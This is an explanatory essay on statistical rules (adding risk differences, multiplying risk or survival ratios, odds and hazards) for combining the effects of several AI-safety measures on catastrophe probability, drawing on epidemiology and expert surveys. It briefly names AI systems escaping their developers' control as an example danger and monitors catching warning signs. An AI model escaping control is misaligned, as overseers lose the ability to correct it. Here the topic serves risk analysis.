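# How to combine multiple safety interventions in quantitative AI catastrophe estimates

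## The problem: two measures, one probability

Many researchers and forecasters have estimated the probability that artificial intelligence will cause a catastrophe, such as human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over society. These estimates also help in judging interventions, meaning policies, training methods or defences meant to lower that probability. The more an intervention lowers the probability, the more it is worth. Estimating the effect of one intervention is hard, and governments and AI companies can adopt several at once. The interventions' separate effects do not determine their combined effect, so estimating it requires choosing a rule for combining them.

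Suppose a forecaster puts the probability of catastrophe at 80% with neither of two safety measures in place, 40% with only measure A, and 48% with only measure B. (These figures are made up for illustration.) Defensible rules for combining the measures give probabilities from 8% to 40% with both in place.

The 80% is the forecaster's baseline risk, the probability of catastrophe over a stated period without the interventions under assessment. The period matters because 80% by 2035 is a very different forecast from 80% by 2100. Excluding the interventions matters because a figure that already assumes some safeguards can't serve as a baseline for judging them.

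### Four ways to state an effect

A scale is the measure on which a forecaster states an effect and assumes that it stays constant. Medicine has the most practice with such scales. *Choosing effect measures and computing estimates of effect* (Higgins, Li and Deeks, 2023) lists the risk difference, the risk ratio and the odds ratio among the standard choices for outcomes that either happen or do not. Studies that follow patients over time also use the hazard ratio. All four measures can also be used for catastrophe risk.

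The risk difference is the baseline risk minus the risk with the intervention, in percentage points. For A it is 40 points. The risk ratio is the risk with the intervention divided by the baseline risk, so for A it is 0.5. A ratio alone doesn't show how large the risks are. *What's the Risk*, a short guide to these measures, points out that risks of 0.2% and 0.1% have the same ratio as risks of 90% and 45%.

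Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not. A risk of 80% means odds of 0.8/0.2, or 4. With A in place, the risk is 40% and the odds are 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67. The odds ratio is the odds with the intervention divided by the odds without it, which for A is one sixth.

The last scale brings in time. The hazard is the rate at which an event arrives at a given moment, provided that it has not arrived already; *Survival Analysis Part I* defines it for a patient as the instantaneous event rate given survival so far. Summing the hazard over the whole period gives the cumulative hazard, H. To get from H to a probability, cut the period into n short stretches, each with a chance H/n of catastrophe. The chance of getting through all of them is (1 − H/n)^n, which approaches e^(−H) as the stretches shrink. The probability of catastrophe is therefore 1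 − e^(−H), and going the other way, H = −ln(1 − p). A baseline of 80% corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.609. Spread evenly over twenty years, that is a rate of about 0.08 a year. (H can exceed 1 because it is a sum of rates and not itself a probability.)

| Scale | Baseline | With A alone | With B alone | Effect of A | Effect of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk, as a difference | 80% | 40% | 48% | 40 points | 32 points |
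| Risk, as a ratio | 80% | 40% | 48% | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Odds | 4.00 | 0.667 | 0.923 | 0.167 | 0.231 |
| Cumulative hazard | 1.609 | 0.511 | 0.654 | 0.317 | 0.406 |

Each row describes the same two measures, and A outperforms B in every one. But a reported effect is ambiguous unless its scale is named. If the starting risk is 80%, "it cuts the danger in half" could mean that a measure halves the risk (leaving 40%), the cumulative hazard (leaving 55%), or the odds (leaving 67%). Medical writers make this mistake often enough that *How hazard ratios can mislead and why it matters in practice* warns against reading a hazard ratio of 0.5 as a 50% cut in a patient's risk of relapse or death.

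### "No interaction" on which scale?

An interaction between A and B is a joint effect that differs from the one predicted from their separate effects on a chosen scale. The prediction depends on the scale, so a forecaster who assumes that A and B don't interact because they are unrelated still needs to specify a scale to work out their joint effect.

The standard illustration is the risk of lung cancer from smoking and asbestos. VanderWeele and Knol (2014), in *A Tutorial on Interaction*, use data in which the risk was 0.11% for people with neither exposure, 0.67% with asbestos alone, 0.95% with smoking alone and 4.5% with both. Smoking alone adds 0.84 percentage points to the risk and asbestos alone adds 0.56, so addition predicts 1.51% for people with both. The actual risk was almost three points higher, which is a large positive interaction. On the ratio scale, smoking multiplies the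 risk by 8.6 and asbestos by 6.1, so multiplication predicts about 5.8%. The actual risk was lower than that, so on this scale the interaction in the same data is negative.

Nor is this a quirk of one dataset. VanderWeele and Knol report a general result: if both factors affect the outcome, there must be an interaction on at least one of these two scales. The algebra is short. Write p for the baseline risk, a for the risk with A alone and b for the risk with B alone. If the differences add, both measures together leave a + b − p. If the ratios multiply, they leave ab/p. Subtract the first from the second and the result is

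(p − a)(p − b)/p,

which is zero only if one of the measures does nothing. For the forecaster's A and B it is 40 × 32/80, or 16 percentage points. The two predictions cannot both be right, and "they don't interact" does not choose between them.

Designers of clinical trials face the same difficulty. In a factorial trial, some patients get treatment A, some get B, some get both and some get neither. To work out how many patients they need, the designers must first guess the event rate in the group that gets both. Walter and Belo (2023), in *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials*, show that this guess depends on whether the designers assume no interaction in differences, in ratios or in odds. Trialists can later observe the group that gets both, though Walter and Belo warn that such trials often have too few patients to detect an interaction. Nobody can repeat the century with each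 combination of safety measures, so the joint figure for AI catastrophe has to come from an argument about how the measures work.

### Which scenarios each measure blocks

Suppose there are 100 equally likely ways the future could go with neither measure in place, each described in enough detail to settle whether it ends in catastrophe. Eighty of them do. Measure A would prevent 40 of those catastrophes, and measure B would prevent 32. Their combined effect depends on the overlap, which is the number of catastrophes counted in both groups. Together the measures prevent 40 + 32 minus the overlap, so 8 plus the overlap remain.

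The lists may have nothing in common. Perhaps A stops terrorists from getting help with biological weapons, B stops AI systems from escaping their developers' control, and none of the catastrophes they prevent involves both dangers. The overlap is then zero and 8 catastrophes remain.

Or one list may contain the other. Suppose A and B are both monitors that detect the same warning sign, and A is more sensitive, so it catches everything B catches. The overlap is then 32, and 40 catastrophes remain. B adds nothing once A is in place, even though it looked effective when assessed alone.

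Statistical independence lies between these two cases. It means that knowing whether A would block a particular catastrophic scenario doesn't help predict whether B would. B blocks 32 of the 80 scenarios, or 40%, so it also blocks 40% of the 40 that A blocks. The overlap is therefore 16, and 24 scenarios remain unblocked. Independence is as much a claim about the world as the other two cases are, and it is easy to assume by accident. Safeguards that fail for the same underlying reason, for instance, tend to succeed in the same easy scenarios, which increases the overlap. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, find that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to neglect such dependencies between events.

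The forecaster's figures of 80%, 40% and 48% are compatible with any overlap from 0 to 32 percentage points. Anyone who applies a combination rule to them is guessing the overlap, whether or not they notice.

All this assumes that each measure blocks the same scenarios whether or not the other is present, which is sometimes false. A law that lets a regulator order the shutdown of a dangerous system may achieve very little without tests that reveal which systems are dangerous, and the tests may achieve very little if nobody has the power to act on the results. Together they block scenarios that neither blocks alone, so the joint risk can fall below 8%. Measures can also weaken each other. If a company relaxes its internal checks because an outside monitor is watching, some scenarios that the checks used to block become possible again, and if there are enough of these, the joint risk could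 exceed 40%.

A measure's effect also depends on how a catastrophe comes about. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, contrasts AND models with OR models. In an AND model, every condition must hold for the catastrophe to occur, as with the six conditions in Joseph Carlsmith's account of power-seeking AI. In an OR model, such as Nate Soares's, any one of several conditions is enough. Removing a single condition therefore prevents the catastrophe in an AND model but leaves the other routes open in an OR model. Engineers represent this difference with AND and OR gates in a fault tree.

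### Why a high baseline makes the choice matter

People who assess rare accidents can often ignore the choice of which ratio to multiply, because it makes little difference when the baseline risk is low. Suppose the baseline is 20% instead of 80% and the measures keep their risk ratios, so that A alone reduces the risk to 10% and B alone to 12%. Multiplying the risk ratios gives a joint risk of 6.0%, multiplying the odds ratios gives 5.7%, and multiplying the hazard ratios gives 5.9%. These results differ by at most 0.3 percentage points, which is too little to matter because no forecast of AI catastrophe is that precise.

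The three rules agree because risk, odds and cumulative hazard are nearly equal when the risk is small. Odds are p/(1 − p), and the divisor is close to 1 when p is small. VanderWeele and Knol note that researchers often treat 10% as the limit for this approximation, and that the outcome has to be rare in every group, not just on average. Similarly, *Population attributable fraction* finds that hazard ratios and risk ratios are close at hazard rates of 0.10 or below. At a risk of 1%, the odds are 0.0101 and the cumulative hazard is 0.01005. At 20%, they are 0.25 and 0.22. At 80%, they are 4 and 1.6, and the three rules give results for A and B that differ by more than ten percentage points.

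Some disagreements remain even when the baseline is low. In the 20% case, adding the differences would leave 2%, and if A blocked every scenario that B blocks, the pair would leave 10%. So the close agreement at 6% is no evidence that 6% is right. It means only that once a forecaster has decided to multiply, the choice of which quantities to multiply makes little difference.

Whether AI catastrophe counts as rare in this sense depends on whose estimate is used. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports the answers of 1,321 AI researchers who were asked for the probability that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. The middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%, and the full range was 0% to 100%. The answers come from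 a 2023 survey, published as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), in which between 41.2% and 51.4% of respondents gave such an outcome more than a 10% chance, depending on the wording of the question.

Estimates from well-known individuals differ just as widely. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, lists Geoffrey Hinton at 10–20%, the Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei at 10–25% and the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99.99%. Some of these people use "doom" to mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society. Hinton told CNN that anyone who gives such a number is making a wild guess.

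These numbers are also hard to use as baselines because most of the questions don't specify what safeguards the respondent should assume. A researcher who answers 5% may think AI is very dangerous but expect governments to deal with it in time. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, removed some of this ambiguity when they surveyed the audience of a talk at Harvard. They reused the researchers' question but told people to assume that AI companies proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention". Before the talk, the median answer among 89 people fell in the 40–60% band. That is far above 5%, but the audience had chosen to attend an event about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the added assumption. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians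 obsolete?*, mentions that Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put the risk of extinction within three years at 70% if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) has the cleanest comparison of risk with and without mitigations. In the study, 272 experts assessed 24 kinds of AI risk over five years, once under business as usual and once with "pragmatic mitigations". They gave 18 of the 24 at least a 10% chance of catastrophe under business as usual, but only five of them more than 10% with the mitigations. The threshold for catastrophe was lower here, for example more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. The experts assessed the mitigations as one package, so their answers give no separate effects to combine.

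With a spread this wide, two people can agree on how well each measure works, yet the choice of rule can change one person's estimate much more than the other's. Suppose, as before, that A halves the risk and B cuts it by two fifths. For a researcher at the survey's median of 5%, multiplying risks, odds or hazards gives a joint risk of about 1.5%, and the three results differ by less than 0.02 percentage points. For a researcher at 70%, the top of the middle 90%, the same rules give 21%, 14% and 18% respectively.

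## Adding the percentage points

The simplest rule subtracts every measure's percentage-point cut from the baseline. If p is the baseline and d₁, d₂ and so on are the separate cuts, the joint risk is

p − d₁ − d₂ − …

For the forecaster's A and B, this gives 80 − 40 − 32 = 8%. The answer is exactly right if the two measures block different scenarios and no scenario takes both to block. In that case, A prevents 40 catastrophes in every 100 futures and B prevents 32, whether or not anyone adopts the other measure.

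### Lives and money

The best-known argument for counting in percentage points comes from public health. Multiplying a risk difference by the number of people treated gives the number of cases prevented, while a ratio can't give that number without the baseline risk. VanderWeele and Knol use the example of a drug in short supply that raises the chance of a cure from 2% to 5% in people with one version of a gene and from 4% to 9% in people with another. The ratio is higher in the first group (2.5 against 2.25), but 100 doses cure three extra people in that group and five in the second. In their lung-cancer data, asbestos multiplies the risk by 6.1 for non-smokers and 4.7 for smokers, but it adds 0.56 percentage points to a non-smoker's risk and 3.55 to a smoker's. Removing asbestos from smokers' homes first would therefore save more lives.

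The same reasoning applies to AI catastrophe. Halving an 80% risk averts 40 percentage points, while halving a 2% risk averts one. If the catastrophe would kill everyone alive, about eight billion people, each 0.01 point averted saves 800,000 lives in expectation. Some funders and forum writers therefore judge interventions by the cost of averting one basis point (0.01 percentage points) of existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. A grantmaker who estimates how many basis points each grant averts and then adds them up is using the additive rule.

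But this argument is about how much a reduction is worth. The doctors with 100 doses already know the cure rate in all four groups, whereas the forecaster still has to estimate the risk with both measures in place. The forecaster could do that by multiplying odds or building a detailed model, then report the result in percentage points. Adding the points to predict the joint risk needs a separate argument about causes.

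### Rothman's causal pies

The epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman's 1976 model of causation supplies this defence. *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Rothman and Greenland, 2005) introduces the model with the example of a light switch. Flipping the switch turns on the light only if the building has power, the wiring is sound and the bulb works. People call the switch the cause because it is the last thing to change, but it is one of several components.

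In the model, a component cause of a case of disease is a condition without which that case would not have happened when it did. A sufficient cause is a complete set of components that inevitably produces the disease, with nothing superfluous in it. Epidemiologists draw each sufficient cause as a pie with one slice per component. Removing any slice stops that pie from producing disease. A disease usually has several pies, and one factor can be a slice in some but not others. The slices need not act at the same time. In another of Rothman and Greenland's examples, the pie for a broken hip includes both a head injury that damaged the person's balance and the icy path they slipped on years later.

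With two harmful exposures, such as asbestos and smoking, there are four kinds of pie, which contain neither exposure, only asbestos, only smoking, or both. Each pie also contains other conditions, most of them unknown. *On causal and preventive interdependence* (Pearce and Greenland, 2023) gives an invented example of 1,000 people with both exposures, of whom 35 get lung cancer. One case comes from a pie with neither exposure, four from pies with only asbestos, nine from pies with only smoking, and 21 from pies with both.

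Among 1,000 people in each group, a researcher would observe one case with neither exposure, five with asbestos alone, ten with smoking alone and 35 with both. Adding the differences predicts only 1 + 4 + 9 = 14 cases for people with both exposures. The excess of 21 equals the number of cases that needed both. This is why many epidemiologists take an excess over addition as evidence that two factors act in the same causal mechanism. The definition of synergy in *Evaluating synergistic effects among multiple factors in disease causation* is still based on that link.

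The model is the best justification for the additive rule. If no case requires both factors, and there is no case that each factor would have been enough to cause by itself, the risk differences must add. There is no comparable result for ratios or odds.

To apply the model to safety measures, treat a missing measure as the harmful exposure. Some catastrophes happen only if A is missing, and B makes no difference to them. Some happen only if B is missing. A third group happens only if both are missing, so either measure would prevent them; let s be their share of all futures, in percentage points. In a fourth group one gap is enough, no matter which, so only A and B together would prevent them; let c be their share. If neither measure ever causes a catastrophe, the forecaster's joint risk is

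8 + s − c.

The s group is the overlap between what A blocks and what B blocks. The c group includes futures that contain two unrelated dangers, which is easy to overlook. Suppose two independent dangers each have a 50% chance of ending in catastrophe, so the baseline is 75%. Removing either danger leaves 50%, a cut of 25 points. Removing both leaves 0%, but adding the two cuts would predict 25%. Measures against separate dangers therefore add exactly only if the dangers never occur in the same future, or if s and c happen to cancel.

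Such cancelling can also mislead a researcher who finds that two effects add exactly. Pearce and Greenland describe a group of two people, one who falls ill from either of two exposures and one who falls ill only from both together. Either exposure alone makes half the group ill and both make everyone ill, so the effects add exactly (50% + 50% = 100%), even though the second person's illness depends on the combination.

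### Asbestos and smoking in real workers

Hammond, Selikoff and Seidman (1979) produced the classic data on a joint effect. From the 17,800 members of an insulation workers' union, they selected 8,220 men who were first exposed to asbestos more than 20 years earlier and whose smoking habits they knew. They compared these men with 73,763 men from an American Cancer Society study who had similar schooling and had worked with dust, fumes or chemicals. The rates below are lung-cancer deaths per 100,000 man-years (one man-year is one man followed for one year). *Asbestos-Related Diseases* (1984), which reprints the rates in rounded form, notes that they are adjusted for age and based on death certificates. The last two rows are calculated from the first three.

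| Group | Deaths per 100,000 man-years | Ratio to men with neither exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Neither exposure | 11.3 | 1.00 |
| Asbestos only | 58.4 | 5.17 |
| Smoking only | 122.6 | 10.85 |
| Both | 601.6 | 53.24 |
| Both, if the differences added | 169.7 | 15.02 |
| Both, if the ratios multiplied | 633.6 | 56.07 |

The real rate is within about 5% of what multiplication predicts and 3.5 times what addition predicts.

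Epidemiologists often measure the gap with the relative excess risk due to interaction, or RERI. Write p₁₁ for the risk with both exposures, p₁₀ and p₀₁ for the risks with one, and p₀₀ for the risk with neither. The excess over addition is p₁₁ − p₁₀ − p₀₁ + p₀₀. Many studies publish only ratios, so divide everything by p₀₀:

RERI = RR₁₁ − RR₁₀ − RR₀₁ + 1,

where each RR compares one group with the people who have neither exposure. A RERI of zero means that the differences add exactly. For the insulation workers it is 53.24 − 10.85 − 5.17 + 1 = 38.22. The excess alone is 38 times the death rate of men with neither exposure, and it makes up 72% of the rate among men with both. In the smaller dataset that VanderWeele and Knol use, the RERI is 27.18.

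Later data suggest a weaker joint effect. Safety+Health's *Smoking, asbestos exposure ups workers' lung cancer death risk* reports an analysis of more than 2,000 exposed workers, in which asbestos multiplied the death rate by 5.2 among non-smokers, and asbestos and smoking together multiplied it by more than 28. If smoking alone still multiplied the rate by about 11, adding the effects would predict a ratio of 15 and multiplying them would predict 56, so 28 lies between the two.

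### What an excess can prove

Inferring a shared mechanism from a positive RERI requires some assumptions. First, VanderWeele and Knol require that researchers have dealt with confounding for both exposures, meaning other differences between the groups that could explain the result. Hammond and colleagues had no accurate record of how much asbestos each man had breathed. If the smokers among the insulators also did the dustiest jobs, some of the apparent joint effect would be due to their heavier asbestos exposure.

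The meaning of a positive RERI also depends on whether either exposure ever protects anyone. Nobody thinks that smoking prevents lung cancer in some people, but alcohol may well prevent strokes in some and cause them in others. If neither exposure is ever protective, any RERI above 0 shows that some people who fall ill with both exposures would not have fallen ill with only one. No data can confirm this assumption. Without it, as *Sharp bounds on sufficient-cause interactions under the assumption of no redundancy* explains, we have to estimate nine classes of pie from four observed risks.

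Researchers who don't want to make that assumption can still draw the conclusion if the RERI is above 1, because the risk with both exposures is then greater than the sum of the two single-exposure risks. The people who would fall ill with only one exposure are therefore too few to account for everyone who falls ill with both. A RERI above 2 also shows that some of these people would have stayed healthy with neither exposure. The insulation workers' RERI of 38 is far above every threshold, so it supports these conclusions unless confounding explains it.

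Even then, two exposures that act through "the same mechanism" may not affect how each other works. Siemiatycki and Thomas (1981) warned that quite different biological processes can produce the same statistical pattern. In their example, which VanderWeele and Knol retell, a disease develops in two independent stages, each with a 1% chance, so the baseline risk is 0.01%. One exposure raises the chance of the first stage to 2%, and another raises the chance of the second stage to 5%. Neither affects how the other works. The risks are 0.02% with the first exposure, 0.05% with the second and 0.10% with both. Relative to the baseline, these are 2, 5 and 10, so the RERI is 10 − 2 − 5 + 1 = 4.

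That is above the strictest threshold, and the formal conclusion is true: some people do get the disease only because they had both exposures. But the exposures act on different steps of a process that needs both steps, and they never interact directly in the body. An AI catastrophe might have the same structure, for example if a developer has to train a dangerous system and then also fail to notice that it is dangerous. The combined effect of better training methods and better tests could then be very different from the sum of their separate effects, even if separate teams developed them without any contact. The fact that two measures are unrelated is therefore a poor reason to add their effects.

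The forecaster also has to reason in the opposite direction from the epidemiologist, starting from the mechanisms. Hammond and colleagues observed the death rate among men with both exposures, and others could infer something about mechanisms from that.

### Attributable fractions

An attributable fraction is the share of cases that would not have happened without a given factor. Among the insulation workers who smoked, the lung-cancer death rate was 601.6. Without the smoking it would have been 58.4, so smoking accounts for 90% of their lung-cancer deaths. Without the asbestos it would have been 122.6, so asbestos accounts for 80%. Both figures treat the differences between the groups as causal. They correctly add up to 170% because most of these men would have escaped lung cancer if either exposure had been absent, so their deaths are counted under both smoking and asbestos.

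Rothman and Greenland give an example from the 1970s. Scientists at the US National Institutes of Health proposed that exposures at work accounted for as much as 40% of cancer. Critics replied that smoking, diet, alcohol and other causes already accounted for so much cancer that far less than 40% was left. The estimate may have been too high, but this objection was invalid because it assumed that each cancer has only one cause. Rothman and Greenland conclude that the sum of attributable fractions has no upper limit.

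A report on AI risk could correctly attribute 50% of the danger to the lack of measure A, 40% to the lack of B and 30% to the lack of C. How to divide the credit when a government adopts all three is a separate problem. The error is to convert these fractions into percentage points and subtract them all. From a baseline of 80%, the cuts would be 40, 32 and 24 points, giving a joint risk of −16%.

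### Where the sum breaks down

A negative probability is at least an obvious failure. Statisticians have the same problem when they fit additive models to data. VanderWeele and Knol note that such models often fail to converge because nothing in them keeps the predicted probabilities between 0 and 1. Replacing −16% with zero doesn't help much, because the forecaster would then be claiming that the three measures together make catastrophe impossible, although the best of them leaves a 40% risk by itself. It is better to treat the negative number as evidence that the measures overlap. If the three estimates are right, some of the measures must block the same scenarios, and at least 16 of the 96 points must be double counted.

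Most double counting is harder to spot. Adding the reductions from A and B leaves a risk of 8%, which is possible. But a funder who pays a fixed price per percentage point would pay for 72 points and get only 56 if A and B block scenarios independently, or 40 if B blocks only scenarios that A already blocks.

An estimate in percentage points also depends on the baseline risk for which it was made. The forecaster judged that A cuts a risk of 80% by 40 points, or half. With B in place, the risk is 48%, so if A still cuts 40 points, it removes 83% of the remaining risk. That should happen if B prevents only scenarios that A could not have blocked. Otherwise, there is no obvious reason for A to become so much more effective. If the baseline falls to 30% for some unrelated reason, a cut of 40 points is impossible.

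The pie model explains why. Rothman and Greenland point out that the strength of a cause depends on how common its partners are, the other slices of the pies it belongs to. The same factor, acting through the same mechanism, has a weak effect where a partner it needs is rare and a strong effect where that partner is common. A law that lets regulators shut down dangerous AI systems might avert many percentage points of risk in a world where companies often build such systems, and almost none where they rarely do.

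Medical trials offer some evidence on how well risk differences carry over from one setting to another. VanderWeele and Knol cite a review of 125 meta-analyses, which pool trials of the same treatment. In 47% of the meta-analyses, the trials disagreed by more than chance would readily explain when the reviewers measured effects as risk differences, compared with 35% when they used odds ratios. In a second review, which covered 78 meta-analyses, the figures were 35% for risk differences, 29% for odds ratios and 27% for risk ratios. VanderWeele and Knol are unsure how much this shows, because the tests may be better at detecting disagreement on the difference scale.

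### Small increments

A grantmaker who adds basis points can reasonably answer much of this criticism by pointing out that most grants remove a tiny fraction of the risk, while the measures in the examples above remove a third or half of it. Under independence, the overlap between two measures is d₁d₂/p. That is 16 points for A and B, but only 0.01 × 0.01/80, or about a millionth of a point, for two grants that each cut one basis point from a risk of 80%.

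The errors do build up as the portfolio grows. Let S be the sum of the separate cuts from a large number of small, independent measures. Each removes a small share of whatever risk the others leave, so the remaining risk approaches p·e^(−S/p) and the joint cut is p(1 − e^(−S/p)). With a baseline of 80%:

| Sum of the separate cuts | Joint cut if the measures are independent | Overstatement from adding |
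|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 0.99 points | 0.6% |
| 8 points | 7.6 points | 5% |
| 40 points | 31.5 points | 27% |
| 80 points | 50.6 points | 58% |

Adding is good enough for almost any practical purpose in the first row, and probably in the second. The error depends on the size of S relative to the baseline. If a researcher puts the risk at 5%, an S of one percentage point is already a fifth of the baseline, and adding overstates the measures' joint effect by 10%.

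Adding percentage points can therefore mislead even when the risk is low, as the two-stage disease shows if we remove exposures instead of adding them. With both exposures, the risk is 0.10%. Removing only the first cuts the risk by 0.05 percentage points, and removing only the second cuts it by 0.08. These cuts add up to 0.13 points, which is more than the whole risk, but removing both exposures would leave a risk of 0.01%.

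Adding percentage points is approximately correct only when the reductions are both small and close to independent. Suppose two grants pay for monitors that catch the same scenarios, and each grant alone would lower the risk of catastrophe by one basis point. Together they would still lower it by one, but adding gives two. The sum is double the true figure however small the reductions are.

Within those limits, adding is a reasonable way to compare the next few grants. It doesn't support the forecaster's 8%, because the reductions are too large: A alone removes half of the baseline and B removes two fifths. A fixed price per basis point also can't hold for long. If it did, the last basis point would cost no more than the first, and at a hypothetical $50 million each, $400 billion would remove all 8,000 basis points of an 80% risk.

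## Multiplying the risk that remains

The multiplicative rule multiplies the baseline by every measure's risk ratio. If p is the baseline and r₁, r₂ and so on are the ratios, the joint risk is

p × r₁ × r₂ × …

For the forecaster's A and B, this gives 80% × 0.5 × 0.6 = 24%. The product cannot fall below zero. A third measure that would cut the baseline by 30% on its own lowers the risk to 16.8%, whereas subtracting percentage points gave −16%.

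The rule combines an identity with one assumption. With both measures in place, a catastrophe happens only if the future was heading for one anyway, A fails to block it and B fails to block it. As long as neither measure causes catastrophes or changes what the other can block, the joint risk is

P(catastrophe at baseline) × P(A fails) × P(B fails, given that A fails),

where both failure probabilities refer only to futures that would end in catastrophe at baseline. This is true for any overlap. The forecaster knows that the first factor is 80% and the second is 0.5, but doesn't know the third. B fails in 60% of all the catastrophic scenarios, and that needn't be its failure rate among the ones that get past A. The multiplicative rule assumes statistical independence, which makes the two rates equal: B blocks the same fraction of the scenarios A lets through as of all scenarios.

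### Insect sprays and noisy causes

Pharmacologists call this rule Bliss independence, after the entomologist C. I. Bliss, who published a model of how poisons act together in 1939. If one drug alone affects a share a of its targets and another affects a share b, the two together should affect a + b − ab. Subtracting ab avoids counting twice the targets that both drugs would affect. For the safety measures, a is 0.5 and b is 0.4, so together they block 0.5 + 0.4 − 0.2 = 70% of the catastrophes. That leaves 30% of the original 80%, which is 24%, as before. Pharmacologists call two drugs synergistic if they do better than the formula predicts.

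In *Mindel C. Sheps*, Huitfeldt (2022) traces the idea back further, to a 1925 paper by W. S. Abbott of the US Department of Agriculture. Abbott wanted to measure how well insect sprays work when some insects would die anyway. If 20% die without the spray and 60% die with it, the spray killed half of the 80% that would have lived.

In 1997, the psychologist Patricia Cheng used the same arithmetic in a theory of how people judge causes. In computer science, the part of her theory about prevention is called the noisy-AND-NOT model. An effect occurs if its cause is present AND NOT blocked by a preventer, and the preventer is "noisy" because it works only some of the time. If several preventers work independently, the fraction that gets past all of them is the product of the fractions that get past each one.

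Huitfeldt takes these repeated discoveries as a sign that the idea is natural. They show that it's the obvious model for preventers that work independently, but they aren't evidence that any two AI safety measures work that way.

### Counting the living or the dead

Mindel Sheps, a Canadian physician and biostatistician, also gave a causal argument for the risk ratio in "Shall We Count the Living or the Dead?", published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1958. One of her examples was the polio vaccine. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 in every 10,000 unvaccinated children get polio, and 40 in every 10,000 vaccinated children do. If the vaccine never causes polio, it prevents 60 of the 100 cases that would otherwise occur, so the 60% fall in cases is the share of would-be patients it protects. The number of healthy children rises by about 0.6%, but that percentage isn't the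 share of any group of children that the vaccine protects.

With smoking, Sheps reversed the argument. Smoking kills people who would otherwise have lived, so the natural measure of its effect is the percentage fall in survivors. She therefore recommended using the ratio of bad outcomes for interventions that prevent harm, and the ratio of good outcomes, or survival ratio, for exposures that cause harm.

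Huitfeldt, Fox and colleagues (2021) revived the argument in *Shall we count the living or the dead?* and rebuilt it with Rothman's causal pies. In their model, a treatment affects only people who have a "switch", a feature or combination of features that makes them respond. Suppose doctors give penicillin for a throat infection that can lead to rheumatic fever. Half of the patients have a strain of bacteria that penicillin always defeats, and the rest have one that it never affects. If the strain is unrelated to a patient's risk of rheumatic fever, penicillin cuts the risk from 2% to 1% in a low-risk group and from 20% to 10% in a high-risk group. The risk ratio is 0.5 in both groups because it equals the share of patients without the switch. The risk difference is one percentage point in the first group and ten in the second.

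Their example of a harm shows how much the choice can matter. An Israeli study found that a Covid-19 vaccine multiplied the risk of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, by 3.2. A doctor who applies that ratio to a patient with a 1% risk predicts 3.2%. But the study's results also fit a model in which about 27 people in a million carry a switch that makes the vaccine harmful to them. Under that model, the patient's risk rises only to 1.0027%.

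Combining safety measures poses the same problem that Sheps and her successors studied in medicine, which was how to carry an effect from one group of patients to another. A world that already has B is a new population with a baseline of 48%, and the forecaster needs to know which measure of A's effect will carry over from the old baseline of 80%. If A prevents a fixed fraction of would-be catastrophes, its risk ratio carries over. Huitfeldt and colleagues need two strong assumptions to reach this conclusion. The treatment must never cause the outcome it's meant to prevent, and the factors that determine whether it works must be independent of baseline risk. For the forecaster, the second assumption means that A would have been as likely to block the scenarios B has removed as the ones that remain.

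In *Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference*, Colnet, Josse and colleagues (2023) compare how well different measures of effect generalise to new populations. They conclude that the risk difference, which treats an effect as adding or subtracting percentage points, does best overall, but for outcomes that either happen or do not, this result holds only at some baseline risks. They then use a model based on Russian roulette, in which one round with one bullet in six chambers kills a sixth of the players who would otherwise have lived. The round raises a 1% risk of death to 17.5% but an 80% risk only to 83.3%, so the risk difference falls from 16.5 points to 3.3, while the survival ratio stays at five sixths. For effects of this kind, they agree with Sheps that the risk ratio suits treatments that help and the survival ratio suits ones that harm.

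They also give a real example in which treatment multiplied the risk of stroke by 0.6 in two groups of patients. Without treatment, 1.5% of patients with mildly raised blood pressure would have a stroke within five years, compared with 20% of those with moderately raised blood pressure. Treatment therefore reduced the risk by 0.6 percentage points in the first group and 8 in the second.

### When the risk ratio is the wrong one

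Huitfeldt and colleagues make an exception for death from any cause. Penicillin can guarantee that a patient won't get rheumatic fever, but no drug can guarantee that a patient won't die of something else. "AI catastrophe" is a similarly broad category. A measure that reliably stops terrorists from using AI to build a biological weapon does nothing about an AI system that escapes its developer's control.

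Cancer screening is an example of an intervention that can't prevent part of the risk. In the NordICC trial, which invited people for a colonoscopy, some participants already had bowel cancer, which screening couldn't prevent. *Choosing a sensible contrast makes “prevalence bias” irrelevant in screening colonoscopy trials* describes how the result changes with different guesses about the number of these cases. As analysts exclude more of them, the risk ratio falls from 0.82 to 0.48 even though the screening is beneficial, while the survival ratio and the risk difference don't change.

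The rule gives the wrong answer for the two independent dangers from the discussion of adding. Removing either one cuts the risk from 75% to 50%, a risk ratio of two thirds. Multiplying the original 75% by both ratios predicts that removing both dangers would leave a 33% risk, but the correct answer is 0%. Multiplying the chance of survival instead gives the correct answer, because removing the first danger doubles survival from 25% to 50% and removing the second doubles it again to 100%.

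Each of these dangers acts as a switch that makes catastrophe certain unless a particular measure is in place. Huitfeldt and colleagues argue that such switches are rare in biology, and suggest that evolution removed most of them. Our ancestors had no penicillin, so a gene that made people ill without it would have died out. That explanation doesn't apply to advanced AI, which humanity has never lived with. Forecasters have to judge case by case whether a safety measure switches off a fraction of all catastrophes or removes one danger among several.

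Multiplying survival chances isn't a safe default either. The forecaster's baseline estimate of the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 20%. A triples it to 60%, and B multiplies it by 2.6, to 52%. Applying both ratios gives 20% × 3 × 2.6 = 156%, which is impossible. The forecaster can infer that A and B can't be acting on separate, independent dangers, because then the result could not exceed 100%.

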